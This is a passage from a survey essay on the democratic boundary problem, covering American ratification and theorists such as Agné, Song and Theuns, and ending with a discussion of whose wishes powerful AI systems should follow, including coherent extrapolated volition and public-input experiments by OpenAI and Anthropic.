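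Agné thinks Rousseau's difficulty matters less today, because founders now write constitutions for people who already live under some national or international law. In his view, the hardest problem is still deciding who belongs to the people.

### Ratifying the American Constitution

The Constitution that a convention in Philadelphia proposed in September 1787 begins "We the People of the United States". Each state was to elect a special convention to consider it, and it would take effect among the ratifying states once nine of the thirteen had approved it. The drafters had departed from the Articles of Confederation, the agreement that had joined the states since 1781, under which any change needed the consent of all thirteen legislatures.

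In most states, men who could vote for the lower house could also vote for convention delegates. These were generally free men over 21 who owned some property or paid taxes, and in several states they included free Black men. New York dropped its property test for this vote. New Jersey's law did not bar women who owned property, but women could not vote anywhere else. Nearly 700,000 enslaved people could not vote either, though the drafters counted each of them as three-fifths of a person when distributing House seats. Nobody consulted the Native nations, and the new government was soon at war with several of them.

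The historian Charles Beard estimated in 1913, from incomplete records, that about 160,000 men voted for delegates. That is about 4 per cent of the 3.9 million people counted in the 1790 census, or about 8 per cent of those aged 16 and over. Many eligible men did not vote, but this counts less against the result than the exclusion of people who had no choice. Kalyvas says that the legitimacy of a democratic founding depends on how inclusive, free and equal participation in it is. By that standard the state elections were an improvement on Philadelphia, where 55 delegates had met in secret, but most of the people the Constitution would govern had no part in either.

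Ratifications were also counted by state. Delaware's counted as much as Virginia's, although Virginia had more than twelve times as many people. The nine smallest states, with about 44 per cent of the population, could have put the Constitution into effect. Patrick Henry, who opposed the Constitution in Virginia's convention, asked what right the drafters had to say "We, the people" instead of "We, the states". James Madison had already argued in the *Federalist* papers that Americans would ratify as members of distinct states and not as a single nation. People who agreed about who should vote could therefore still disagree about how to add up the votes.

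### Peoples that stay open

Näsström (2007), in *The Legitimacy of the People*, argues that the make-up of the people needs a justification as much as the government does. Many theorists conclude from the regress that a people's membership is a matter of history, to which democratic theory has nothing to add. Näsström argues that they end up accepting whatever boundary the stronger side imposed. In 2003 she had written that, to be the source of authority, the people "would have to be prior to itself". She doesn't think anyone can close this gap. But if no one can prove that a founding people is the right one, those left out can always challenge it, and she thinks this keeps democratic claims alive.

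American history gives her good evidence. In 1848 a women's rights convention at Seneca Falls rewrote the Declaration's best-known sentence to include women. Four years later Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, told an audience in Rochester that the Fourth of July belonged to them, not to him. Neither Douglass nor the women at Seneca Falls could point to a vote that had made them part of the people. They relied on the difference between the people in whose name the founders had spoken and the much smaller group they had consulted.

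But anyone can challenge the accepted view of who the people are. In December 1860 a convention in South Carolina did so when it called itself "the People of the State of South Carolina" and declared that the state was leaving the Union. Enslaved people were 57 per cent of the state's population. Näsström's argument explains why such challenges never end, but it does not distinguish Douglass's challenge from South Carolina's. A democrat needs a further standard to distinguish them, such as the inclusion of everyone whom the new state would rule.

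In *The Time of Popular Sovereignty* (2011), the political theorist Paulina Ochoa Espejo argues instead that a democratic people is an ongoing process. People are constantly being born, dying, moving and changing their minds, so a people never has a fixed membership and a single will. Thomas Jefferson had worried about something similar in 1789, when he calculated from mortality tables that half of the adults alive at any time would be dead within nineteen years. Ochoa Espejo therefore defines a people as a series of events that are connected because those involved keep making, running and changing shared institutions. On this view, Americans were becoming a people when they ratified the Constitution, and they continued to do so whenever they amended it or extended the vote, so they did not have to be a finished people in 1787.

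This makes Derrida's puzzle much less mysterious, since a process can begin before anyone has a complete list of its participants. But the people who take part early strongly influence what comes later. Agné points out that once founders have fixed a demos, that demos decides every later proposal to change it. He makes the same point about voting systems and age limits, because anyone who opposes them has to seek change under the rules they oppose. The American founders gave each state two senators and provided that no state could lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. A resident of Wyoming now has more than 65 times as much representation there as a resident of California. Treating the people as a process does not make the first stage fair, and it gives founders little guidance about whom to invite.

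### Letting outsiders take part

Whelan thought that no democratic procedure could establish a people for the first time. Agné (2010) disagrees in *Why democracy must be global*, arguing that a founding can be democratic if people inside and outside the future borders decide on it together.

He first explains why agreement among the founders is not enough. Suppose everyone in a river valley consents to form a state. People downstream may have a good claim to some of the water the new state will control. Inviting them to join does not answer their claim, because they may have wanted to manage the water alone or with someone else. In a chapter on Turkey in Archibugi and Montani's collection *European Democracy and Cosmopolitan Democracy* (2011), Agné adds that a founding binds outsiders merely by excluding them from the new order's decisions. If people have a right to take part in decisions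 that bind them, the people downstream have a right to take part in the founding.

On Agné's account, Whelan's regress never starts, because nobody has to choose the voters if everyone in the world may take part. Arrhenius had once hoped that the regress would end with everybody, whereas Agné begins with everybody. According to Agné, Bartelson (2008) held a similar view, that humanity as a whole should decide the boundaries of particular citizenries.

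Agné's reason for starting with everyone does not come from a vote. He thinks that nobody should count for more than anyone else before people have made a fair decision together. He acknowledges that nationalists may deny this, because they think people owe more to members of their own group. So he escapes the regress much as Arrhenius does, by relying on a moral principle that he thinks democrats already accept.

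Agné considers it illegitimate to decide who the people are by a process that "begins with the exclusion of some people". Nili (2017), in *Democratic Theory, the Boundary Problem, and Global Reform*, replies that exclusion is not wrong in itself, since universities turn away job candidates whose research does not fit their plans. The comparison is weak because people left outside a new state, unlike most job candidates, have no vote for the legislature that makes the rules. Nili argues more persuasively that ordinary morality condemns racist exclusions without a theory of the demos. But this doesn't help much in a case like Ireland's, where neither side's boundary was so plainly immoral.

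Agné's principle requires only that people have the opportunity to take part. He says that Turkey might care whether Cyprus joined the European Union, while New Zealanders might not and could leave the decision to others. If people still object, founders must gradually include more of them "until everyone is satisfied or no one is excluded". Agné regards each enlargement of the Union as a founding because it changes the Union's territory and citizens. He would give applicant countries the same right as members to take part in setting the terms of enlargement. He would also give direct access to groups that an applicant's government does not represent equally, which he thinks probably include women and Kurds in Turkey.

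In 2008 Agné had gone further and suggested that when two groups cannot agree on who belongs, outsiders might decide alone, since nobody disputes their membership. The Council of the League of Nations did something similar in 1921 when it left the Åland Islands under Finnish rule with guarantees of self-government, although about 95 per cent of the islanders who voted in an unofficial poll had wanted to join Sweden. Both countries accepted the decision, and it has lasted. This is good evidence that outsiders can settle a dispute peacefully, but it is hard to call the result democratic when the islanders had no vote on the Council.

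In *Democratic Founding*, the legal scholar Tushnet (2012) accepts that other nations can help create a state that its own residents regard as legitimate, for instance by keeping people safe while rival groups negotiate over who "the people" are. He finds it puzzling that Agné builds a strong claim about the concept of democratic founding on this modest fact. Tushnet is right that giving useful help does not entitle anyone to a vote. Agné needs his other argument, about the people whom a founding excludes, to show that outsiders have that right.

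### One vote per person or one per state

Suppose the European Union treated Turkey as an equal when deciding on enlargement. Existing members must agree unanimously, so Turkey would gain a veto. It would have one vote in 28 if a majority of states were enough, or about 16 per cent of the total if votes followed population, given its 88 million people. Including Turkey settles who takes part, but its influence depends on how votes are counted.

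Agné leaves open whether people or states should have equal representation. The choice would matter a great deal for a worldwide founding. The United Nations has 193 member states, and the world has about 8.3 billion people. If everyone in a country voted the same way, the following countries could approve a founding under three different rules. The shares are based on UN population projections.

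| Rule | Countries that could approve a founding | Share of UN members | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per person, simple majority | The 7 most populous | 4% | 51% |
| One vote per state, simple majority | The 97 least populous | 50% | 3–4% |
| One vote per state, two-thirds majority | The 129 least populous | 67% | 9% |

If each state had one vote, countries with fewer than 300 million people between them could found an order for everyone, while if each person had one vote, seven countries could do it against the wishes of the other 186. A founder could require both majorities, but then either of these groups could block the founding, which would favour whoever was content with the status quo.

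A preliminary vote on whether to give one vote to each person or one to each state would fail in the same way as the two towns' vote on the electorate. About 36 countries have more people than the average UN member, and about four-fifths of the world's population live in them. If people favoured whichever rule gave their own country more weight, one vote per person would win by roughly four to one in a vote of individuals, but one vote per state would win by about 157 to 36 in a vote of states. The result would depend on the rule used for the preliminary vote, even though nobody would be excluded from it.

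Agné could answer that his principle excludes one vote per state. He wants each individual to have the same opportunity to influence a founding, and equal votes for states would give a resident of Tuvalu about 150,000 times the weight of a resident of India. This is a good answer, but it leaves open how large a majority the founders need, because a rule requiring half the votes, two-thirds or all of them can treat every individual alike. Agné cites work by the mathematician Kenneth May, who proved in 1952 that with two options, only simple majority rule treats voters equally, treats the options equally, and lets one changed vote break a tie.

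Founders usually have more than two options. Suppose the world's voters divide into three equal groups over whether to keep separate states, form a league or create a world state.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Separate states | League | World state |
| B | League | World state | Separate states |
| C | World state | Separate states | League |

Of three groups, two prefer separate states to a league, two prefer a league to a world state, and two prefer a world state to separate states. Condorcet, who proved the theorem about competent voters, also discovered this kind of cycle. If the voters compare two options and then put the winner against the third, any of the three can win, depending on which pair they consider first. Someone has to set the order, and even if everyone in the world has a vote, they may have no influence over that order.

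Someone also has to decide what goes on the ballot. Beckman (2018), in *Democratic legitimacy does not require constitutional referendum*, argues that not every provision of a written constitution is necessarily essential to constituent power, so a democratic founding need not always put the whole text to a popular vote. That would make a world founding more manageable, but the founders would have to decide which provisions are essential, and people who disagreed might find their main concern left off the ballot.

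### Age limits and registers

Including everyone cannot mean giving a ballot to infants, so founders need an age limit, and a vote to set that limit would itself need one. Niger and Australia each have about 28 million people. More than half of Niger's people are under 18, so a voting age of 18 would give Niger about 13 million voters and Australia about 21 million. Counting children through their parents would make the two countries nearly equal. Worldwide, lowering the voting age from 18 to 16 would add roughly 270 million voters, nearly as many people as live in the 97 least populous states.

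Someone also has to compile the register. The United Nations tried to do this for a referendum on independence that it set out to hold in 1991 in Western Sahara, a former Spanish colony that Morocco claims. Morocco and the independence movement disagreed about which families belonged to the territory. By early 2000 officials had accepted about 86,000 of some 198,000 applicants and faced more than 130,000 appeals, and the referendum has never taken place.

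Agné's worldwide electorate would avoid that quarrel because nobody would have to prove a connection to a territory, which is an advantage over any narrower rule. Officials would still have to establish that each voter existed, was old enough and had registered only once. The World Bank estimated in 2022 that about 850 million people had no official proof of identity, and in many countries only the government could register them, even though it might prefer that some of them not vote. In *Pluralist Democracy and Non-Ideal Democratic Legitimacy*, Theuns (2021) objects to the all-affected and all-subjected principles on the grounds that whoever applies them needs legitimacy too. This objection is weaker against a worldwide electorate because officials would have fewer hard cases to decide, though they would still have some.

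### People who refuse

Theuns accepts that including everyone would settle who belongs. He objects that citizens could not hold a world government to account, because officials must inform people about their decisions, explain and justify them, and a world government would be too remote for most people to follow. This objection applies more to a world government than to a world electorate, which could vote to keep separate states, as Abizadeh's unbounded demos also allows. But if the majority did choose a world government, someone would have to decide whether it could bind people who wanted none.

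Rousseau thought that the original agreement to form a society had to be unanimous, and that anyone who refused would be a foreigner among the citizens. Once the state existed, choosing to live in its territory counted as consent. Neither solution works for a founding that covers the whole world, because people who refused would have nowhere else to live.

Founders could let people opt out, but this does little to protect them if those who join can make staying out too hard. The American Constitution applied only to states that ratified it. Rhode Island put it to town meetings in March 1788, where most of its supporters stayed away and voters rejected it by about 2,700 to 237. The other states went ahead without Rhode Island, and in May 1790 the United States Senate passed a bill to cut off trade with it. Later that month, a Rhode Island convention ratified the Constitution by 34 votes to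 32.

It also matters who can opt out. Providence, where many merchants supported the Constitution, had threatened to leave Rhode Island and join the Union by itself. If Rhode Island could refuse to follow the other twelve states, it is hard to see why Providence could not refuse to follow Rhode Island, or a household in Providence refuse to follow the town.

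## 2009 to 2024: the case for bounded peoples

If every town and household could refuse to join a new political order, nobody could govern, while an electorate that left nobody out would contain billions of people. Song thinks democratic theory can identify a boundary between these extremes, because people can govern themselves as equals only under certain conditions. David Miller argued in 2009 that the social bonds democracy needs are more likely to develop in fairly small groups. Song argued more broadly in a 2012 article that existing states meet the conditions better than a global demos could, so the demos should normally stop at the state's border.

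### Equality and solidarity

Song agrees with Arrhenius that Whelan was wrong to treat democracy as only a procedure. She regards political equality as part of what democracy is (a constitutive condition) and solidarity as something that helps people achieve political equality (an instrumental condition).

Political equality requires equal rights, such as the vote and freedom of speech and assembly. Song includes freedom of religion because she thinks citizens should justify laws to one another, and they cannot do this as equals if the state suppresses some people's deepest convictions. Citizens also need a fair chance to use their rights. A cleaner with two jobs has the same vote as a retired lawyer, but she has less money to give to a campaign and less time to study bills or attend meetings.

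Solidarity means that people care about one another's interests for their own sake. Citizens need it to compromise, since someone who gives way today has to trust that others will do the same later. They also need it to reduce the inequalities that keep poor people out of politics. Self-interest may lead a well-paid worker to support unemployment insurance, because she could lose her job, but it gives her little reason to pay for housing for people who will always be poorer than she is. Miller has argued that solidarity depends on shared nationality, but Song thinks a common history or political culture may be enough.

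Song sees the state as the main institution that secures these conditions. Its laws and courts settle what rights people have, and its police can enforce them. Over time, strangers within a state have also come to trust one another enough to accept losing a vote. Because a state's population changes slowly, representatives know in advance whom they will answer to. Song calls the state's role "historically contingent but morally relevant". She thinks democrats should be slow to give up states now that they exist, even though they might never have developed.

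Song's evidence on size is weaker than her account of equality. She cites studies that found the highest turnout in small countries such as Malta, but turnout differed mainly between very small countries and all the others. This supports a demos the size of Malta's but does little to show that India's demos is better than a world demos. The economist Andrew Rose found that larger countries scored slightly higher on a widely used index of democracy. Song replies that the index counts Switzerland as fully democratic from the 1840s, more than a century before Swiss women could vote in federal elections. That is a good reason to distrust the index, but without the index there is little evidence either way about very large democracies.

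### Floating demoi

Whelan complains about needing a new electorate for every decision. Song extends this complaint to coercion, since different laws coerce different people, and Theuns calls the resulting electorates floating demoi. To see the difficulty, suppose that three towns of equal size share a budget of £12 million and have three projects to decide on. Each project mainly affects two of the towns, and only those two vote on it.

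| Project | Towns that vote | Town without a vote | Spending approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood barrier | Upton and Midford | Lowmouth | £6 million |
| Bridge | Midford and Lowmouth | Upton | £5 million |
| Hospital | Upton and Lowmouth | Midford | £4 million |

Together the projects cost £15 million, £3 million more than the towns have. Each pair of towns may have chosen sensibly, but no pair can decide which project to cut.

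The towns also find it hard to bargain. Midford might support Upton's hospital in return for a higher flood barrier, but it has no vote on the hospital to trade. If the hospital later goes over budget, the voters who approved it will have no standing council to dismiss, because they formed an electorate only for that decision. Song expects that people would spend most of their time arguing about who should vote rather than about the barrier or the bridge.

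Because the shared budget gives all three towns a stake in every project, a defender of the all-affected principle could include them all in one electorate, which could set priorities and hold a council to account. But this makes the electorate stable by enlarging it, and the same reasoning led Goodin to include the whole world.

Theuns adds that floating demoi would make law enforcement nearly impossible. If each law bound a different set of people, a state would need either a separate police force for each law or a separate list of laws for each person. Nobody could be sure which rules their neighbours had to follow. This objection assumes that the people who vote on a law are the same people it binds. In Miller's terms, reformers could change the constituency and leave the domain alone. For example, foreign crews could vote on a fishing quota while the coast guard enforced it in the same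 waters as before.

Constantly changing electorates are a more serious problem than overlapping ones. In 2022, the United States had more than 39,000 special districts, which run services such as water supply and fire protection and often cross city and county borders. Americans can live with the overlap because the districts last for years and state law settles conflicts between them. The objection about floating demoi therefore works well against a new electorate for each decision. It is weaker against Goodin's later proposal for a higher tier with a regular electorate, and it does not apply to a single world electorate.

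### Against a world state

Song considers a world state separately, because it would have a stable membership and could in principle protect everyone's rights. She takes its most plausible form from the political scientist Alexander Wendt, who thinks a world state could leave countries with their own armies and a good deal of autonomy.

Song first raises the fear of tyranny. Immanuel Kant predicted that a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy, and Rawls expected either a global despotism or a fragile empire full of civil wars. Song adds that corruption would do more damage in a world state because its rulers would have more force. Like Walzer, she also worries that such a state would impose uniformity on cultures that need some separation to survive. These are reasonable fears about a centralized state, but they apply less clearly to the loose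 arrangement Wendt describes.

Song also objects that a larger demos gives each member less of a voice. Iceland has roughly 270,000 registered voters, India had about 970 million in 2024, and the world has nearly six billion adults. An Icelander's vote would count about 3,600 times less in an electorate the size of India's, but an Indian's vote would count only about six times less in a world electorate. If dilution rules out a world demos, it seems to rule out India's too. Song accepts that India already has this problem, and she also relies on the world's much greater variety of languages, religions and cultures.

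She also warns that a powerful country could capture a world state and call its wars police actions. Many people want a world state because power is unequal now, and an undemocratic world state could make that inequality worse. This seems to be her best argument, because it doesn't depend on how many voters a democracy can manage.

For problems that cross borders, Song prefers treaties and confederations, in which states accept a common authority over agreed matters. Governments would then found any new order on their people's behalf. But Song defends states for what they do for political equality, so her argument doesn't support a dictatorship that denies its people equal rights. A founder who followed her reasoning would still need to decide who speaks for people under such a government.

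### Choosing the unit

Miller also wants boundaries that promote political equality and solidarity, but he gives more weight to the possibility of changing them. He thinks that judging a proposed unit requires a theory of how its members are likely to treat one another when they vote. His approach will often favour existing states, but he points out that new borders, either within a federation or through secession, have sometimes allowed people who could not govern themselves together to do so separately.

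In Switzerland, for example, about 52 per cent of voters in seven districts of the canton of Bern, most of them French-speaking, chose in June 1974 to form a new canton. Districts that disagreed could then hold their own votes, and three southern districts stayed with Bern. Municipalities along the new border could vote next. Voters across Switzerland approved the new canton, Jura, in 1978. The town of Moutier stayed with Bern in 1975 but voted in 2021 to join Jura.

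These votes worked because Bern's constitution had set their order in advance. Perry's *Boundaries of Political Communities and the All-Affected Principle* (2024) recommends making such referendums a regular part of democratic systems, like the procedures for amending a constitution. This would help people inside an established order change its borders peacefully, but founders have no such procedure to follow.

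Miller's two values, solidarity and political equality, can also conflict. Northern Ireland's unionist majority had a strong sense of solidarity, but in Derry in the 1960s, unionists held 12 of the 20 city council seats although most voters were Catholic. Miller could say that Northern Ireland failed the test of political equality. But a united Ireland in 1921 would have contained a large unionist minority with little solidarity towards its new government, and his approach gives no formula for deciding which failure would be worse.

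### Self-determination

In *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle*, a chapter of Fung and Gray's 2024 collection, the political theorist Anna Stilz disputes a main reason many supporters give for the all-affected principle, that including everyone affected would let people determine their own lives. She argues that self-determination instead supports rights of individual and collective autonomy, which conflict with a global democracy of all the affected.

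People might lose control over their own affairs when a larger group decides together. For example, ten villages of 100 voters each have to choose a language for their schools, and each choice has some effect on the other villages because families move between them. If each village decides alone, a villager has one vote in 100 on her children's school. If all ten decide together, she gains a vote on nine more schools, but her share of the vote on her children's school falls to one in 1,000, and the other villages can outvote hers by 900 to 100.

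This helps explain why a small country loses something when a large one annexes it, even if the new citizens have equal votes. It also gives existing communities a reason to insist on a right to stay out of a new order. But someone still has to say which communities have that right. Villages may think that each village should decide, while the regional government thinks that the region should, and both can appeal to collective autonomy. Abizadeh objects that arguments from self-determination assume an answer about who the "self" is, and this objection applies here too.

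### States made by force

Many states owe their borders, and some of their solidarity, to violence. In 1923 Greece and Turkey agreed to a compulsory exchange of minorities that uprooted more than 1.5 million people, many of whom had already fled. The exchange made each country more uniform. If solidarity were all that mattered, the expulsions would have strengthened both countries' claims to be the right unit for democracy.

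Song can answer that driving out a minority plainly violates political equality, and she allows that past injustice can be a reason to change a border. But the people who remained could go on to treat one another as equals, and the descendants of those expelled would have no vote among them. Her two conditions explain why the expulsion was wrong, but not how long the victims' families keep a claim to belong.

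Another reply is that shared institutions can produce solidarity as well as depend on it. Perry observes that living under a common system of rules may give people a shared identity, and Song herself says that the state has "become" the site of solidarity. Solidarity across the world may therefore be weak today partly because the world lacks common institutions. Shared institutions do not always have this effect, since Yugoslavs lived under them for most of the seventy years before war broke out in 1991. Still, the reply weakens the argument that a global demos could never work. It is less helpful to founders, who face Rousseau's difficulty again because they need people to agree before the institutions exist.

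Song accepts that bounded states also burden people outside them. She would give long-settled foreigners a vote, as long as this is consistent with political equality for existing citizens, and she discusses several ways to protect people abroad. States could limit themselves by treaty. The political scientist Philippe Schmitter suggested that two countries exchange seats in their parliaments, whose holders could speak, and perhaps vote on some issues. Miller has proposed letting representatives of an affected country speak, but not vote, in another country's legislature. Randomly chosen citizens of the United States and Mexico could also meet to discuss trade and migration and recommend policies to both governments.

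These schemes would make some decisions better informed, but the state that causes the harm has to agree to them. France and Britain might exchange seats because each can harm the other. A powerful country has much less reason to offer seats to a poor one that can do nothing in return, and Song concedes that the stronger side might offer only token representation. She has good reasons for keeping states, but she has not shown that states will treat outsiders fairly.

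### Many answers to one question

Perhaps no single principle can determine who belongs. In *Who Should Decide?* (2024), the political theorist Laura Valentini separates the question of who should make a decision from how they should make it and what they should choose. If Marc wants to give money to charity, he should decide where it goes because it is his money. A university teacher should set her own exam because this usually produces fair, well-designed exams. The reasons differ, but both answers depend on the purpose of the practice and on what is feasible.

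Valentini treats democracy in the same way. She uses the word to mean a set of institutions, including universal suffrage and free elections, and thinks that values such as equality, peace and security justify these institutions in the right circumstances. On her view, there is no separate value of democracy that could tell people whom to include. She also doubts that giving people a vote is enough to bind them to the result. Suppose neighbours hold a referendum and choose an expensive scheme to beautify their street. A resident who never wanted the scheme and didn't vote does not seem to owe a contribution merely because she could have voted. If this is right, sending everyone a ballot would not be enough to bind people who refused to join the founders.

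She tests the rival principles on her own experience as an Italian citizen living in Britain in 2016. She could not vote in that year's referendum on leaving the European Union or in the American presidential election, and she minded being excluded from the referendum much more. Yet she thought the American result mattered more to her, so her stakes do not explain the difference. Subjection does not clearly explain it either, since both countries threatened to punish her if she stole on their territory. Her attachment to Britain also fails to explain it, because she had never resented having no vote in British general elections.

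Valentini suggests two explanations. Britain could easily have let her vote in the referendum, whereas giving the world a vote in American elections would be wholly impractical. She had also moved to Britain on the understanding that European law protected her rights, and the referendum threatened to change those terms without asking her. British voting rules support her first explanation. Residents from other European countries could vote in Scotland's 2014 independence referendum. In 2016, an Australian who had recently settled in Britain could vote, but an Italian who had lived there for twenty years could not. Her second explanation is weaker, as she recognizes, because member states had always had the right to leave.

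Her approach fits ordinary judgements better than a single principle does. But it may be too lenient towards powerful states, since what is feasible depends partly on what they are willing to do. It is also of little help to founders. We can work out who should set an exam because universities already exist and have a purpose, but people founding a new political order disagree about what it is for, and whoever settles its purpose will largely have settled who decides.

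### Power within global institutions

Song had criticized Terry Macdonald's earlier "global stakeholder democracy" proposal for pushing the state aside. Macdonald still defends the all-affected principle, but more narrowly, as a rule for distributing power within institutions that already govern people across borders, including companies and charities as well as states. She calls her view realist because it concerns which institutions deserve the support of people in their actual circumstances, and leaves the question of what a perfectly just world would look like to a separate theory.

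On this view, people can take part in politics without voting or debating, because they also shape institutions by obeying or evading rules, giving or withholding money, and protesting. Macdonald discusses land disputes between palm oil companies and local communities, in which governments, a World Bank complaints office and an industry certification scheme all have some influence. No single body decides these disputes, so there is no one place where the communities could be given a decisive vote.

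Macdonald wants affected people to have power where it would help them, which is not always in the organization closest to the harm. A company may consult villagers even though it has neither the expertise nor the wish to protect their river. The villagers might gain more from a regulator that can pressure the company. This practical advice avoids Goodin's conclusion that everyone should vote on everything.

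Macdonald openly accepts that her approach may leave unjust institutions in place and make political equality harder to secure. Treating behaviour as a political judgement is also a problem, because a villager who obeys a company's rules may approve of them or may be afraid of losing her job. Macdonald does allow for building new institutions, but as gradual additions to the existing system. Her principle can help people gain power in existing institutions, but it was not meant to identify a founding people for an order that would replace them.

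### Reform without a demos

In *Democratic Theory, the Boundary Problem, and Global Reform*, Nili argues that people who want a fairer world should stop trying to base their case on the boundary problem, which he calls "an analytical distraction". He thinks people can see that poverty and oppression give others strong reasons to help, or to admit migrants who need protection, without first working out who belongs to the demos.

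Nili also argues that the implications of Abizadeh's view of borders are too sweeping. Many philosophers think that citizens should obey democratic laws, even ones they dislike, because everyone had an equal say in making them. A state that practised racial segregation could not claim obedience on this basis, because its most fundamental laws would deny equality. Nili says that if closing a border without consulting foreigners also denies their equal standing, states that do this lose their general claim to obedience too. Their citizens would no longer have a duty to obey even an ordinary tax law simply because it was the law. Abizadeh could reply that a state may have authority over its own citizens but not over foreigners at the border. Nili's argument then depends on whether unfairness to outsiders undermines what citizens owe one another, which is less obvious than in the case of segregation.

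His advice is useful to anyone who wants to change a particular policy. A government can admit more refugees or cancel a poor country's debt this year without a theory of the demos. But a founding creates the authority that will make later policies, and several morally acceptable electorates might each choose a different constitution.

### Pluralist democracy

Theuns proposes judging electorates by comparing them with what they replaced. He argues that democracies replace earlier governments that ruled a definite population and denied its members an equal say. When that population wins political rights, it becomes a demos. He calls this pluralist democracy and describes it as a non-ideal standard, meaning that it compares real governments with one another rather than with a perfect one.

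The standard is based on the ideas that nobody's judgement should count for more than anyone else's in politics, and that people may always come to disagree about what is valuable, even if they agree now. Suppose that 9,000 of a country's 10,000 adults belong to one church and vote to disenfranchise everyone else. If the church later shrinks to 4,000 members, they will govern 6,000 people who cannot vote to change the rule. Theuns concludes that everyone permanently subject to the law must be able to take part from the start, whatever the present majority wants.

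This explains why some votes by a narrow electorate deserve respect. In February 1971 Swiss men voted by 66 per cent to give women the federal franchise. No woman took part, but the decision was a clear democratic advance because it gave the vote to many more of the people living under Swiss law. Whether a franchise counts as progress also depends on the date. The one Britain introduced in 1918 was an advance at the time, even though it set a higher voting age for women than for men, but adopting it today would be a serious step backwards.

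Theuns thinks that theorists create the boundary problem by looking for an original moment at which someone constituted the demos, when in reality there were only earlier governments and the people they ruled. He does not claim to have solved the problem, and he admits that his standard will not settle whether Catalonia or West Papua should become independent. He says that people must appeal to other values to decide those cases.

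A founding for all of humanity would make the comparison even harder, because no earlier government has ruled everyone. The new order would replace or limit nearly two hundred states. People living under a dictatorship might gain an equal vote for the first time, while citizens of a democracy would have to share decisions they used to make themselves. Theuns gives no way to weigh the first group's gain against the second group's possible loss.

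## 2004 to 2024: whose wishes AI systems were to follow

While political theorists argued over whose votes should count, a few people began to ask whose wishes a very powerful machine should follow. One was Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, a small American research organization that expected AI to overtake human intelligence. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that such a machine serve humankind as a whole, though not by doing whatever people ask.

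Yudkowsky's example is a man called Fred who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and gives him box A does what he said but doesn't give him what he wants. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew better. To find people's volition, the machine would predict what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. It would act where these predicted wishes strongly agreed. Where they did not, it would leave the matter open or shut itself down.

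Nobody votes in this scheme, and people need not have equal influence. Yudkowsky suggests that a weak, confused preference held by 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent. If strengths add up, each person in the smaller group counts for more than six times as much as each person in the larger one. This resembles Angell and Huseby's weighted votes, except that a machine would measure the stakes. In the same essay, Yudkowsky began to doubt that these rules should govern the machine's first decisions, because people who must compromise on everything can hardly ever abolish the rule that makes them compromise.

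### Whom the machine would count

Yudkowsky starts with everyone alive, about six billion people at the time. He gives the programmers no extra weight, because they are ordinary people who happen to have the job.

To defend this, Yudkowsky imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are capable and cautious enough to build the machine. They ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was building one. The American would ignore advice to follow the Qur'an, so they look for advice he could accept. They tell him not to trust his present opinions, and to count the whole world, since they cannot persuade him to count only Muslims. Yudkowsky then takes this advice himself. He also thinks that counting everyone gives rival groups less reason to fight over who programs the machine.

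A builder who fears being wrong therefore has good reason to also count people who disagree with him. But the argument doesn't explain why the list should consist of living humans. That list includes infants, who cannot give advice or fight over the machine, but excludes chimpanzees and future generations, who can't do so either. Yudkowsky would let the majority of predicted wishes decide later whether to include chimpanzees.

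That majority could also make the group smaller. If 80 per cent of humanity wanted one thing and 20 per cent another, Yudkowsky says, the 80 per cent might disenfranchise the rest. He refuses to rule this out because he thinks programmers who wrote a bill of rights into the machine would be taking over the world. The programmers could only switch the machine off before it became irreversible, or appoint a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no.

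But programmers who write the list of members have already made a choice that may matter as much as any bill of rights. Yudkowsky concedes that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". The machine might later rewrite its rules, including those on membership, but it would be following the wishes of the people the programmers had listed, so the procedure does not choose its own first members. Agné's worldwide founding also begins with everyone because of a moral principle rather than a vote, but Agné would ask people what they want, whereas Yudkowsky's machine would predict it. Yudkowsky says the result would have no moral authority.

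In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed who should belong to the starting group, which he called the "extrapolation base". He pointed out that "everybody" is an incomplete answer, because someone must still decide whether to include embryos, people with severe dementia, the dead, future people, animals and digital minds. One option he suggested was to start with all living adults and use their predicted wishes to decide whether to admit others. He thought borderline cases such as foetuses might make little difference because they were few.

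Animals and digital minds could be far more numerous. Bostrom warned that if the machine acted only on broad agreement, some members of the starting group might block protection for those outside it. For example, if it needed 90 per cent agreement, 11 per cent of living adults could stop it from protecting animals even if the other 89 per cent wanted it to. Bostrom also considered a machine that would simply do what is morally right, which would remove the need to choose a starting group. Arrhenius similarly treats the right electorate as a matter of truth. But the machine's builders would have to specify what "morally right" means, and people might not like what the machine then did.

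Later writing has not resolved the difficulty. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an online explanation of the proposal, still refers to what "currently existing humans" would want. *Time to think about ASI constitutions*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes the proposal as unclear about how to turn many people's opinions into those of a single "we".

### OpenAI's grants

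By 2023 the question had become practical, because companies selling language models, AI systems that produce text, had to decide how the models should respond on divisive subjects. In May, OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in setting rules for AI democratically. The rules had to stay within the law, so there were already limits on what participants could decide before they were recruited.

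*Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (January 2024) reported that OpenAI had picked ten of the nearly 1,000 teams that applied. The teams tried methods such as deliberation by video and public audits of models. VentureBeat's *Is OpenAI's moonshot to integrate democracy into AI tech more than PR* reported that many teams saw public opinion change from one day to the next. They also had trouble reaching people across digital and cultural divides, which could skew their results.

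The news site Rappler reported that 85 per cent of one team's participants supported a clause that a policy should be expanded and updated regularly. People who disagree about what an AI policy should contain could all support that clause. The grants were useful for comparing methods but did not give participants control over OpenAI's models. OpenAI said it would build its own process for collecting outside views and using them in training.

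### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic, another AI company, went further and trained a model on principles that members of the public had proposed. It worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that had already asked Americans to rank the risks of AI in a pilot with OpenAI. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment.

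Anthropic trains its models with a method called Constitutional AI. Developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, though it does not set up offices or elections. During training, a model uses these principles to pick the better of two responses.

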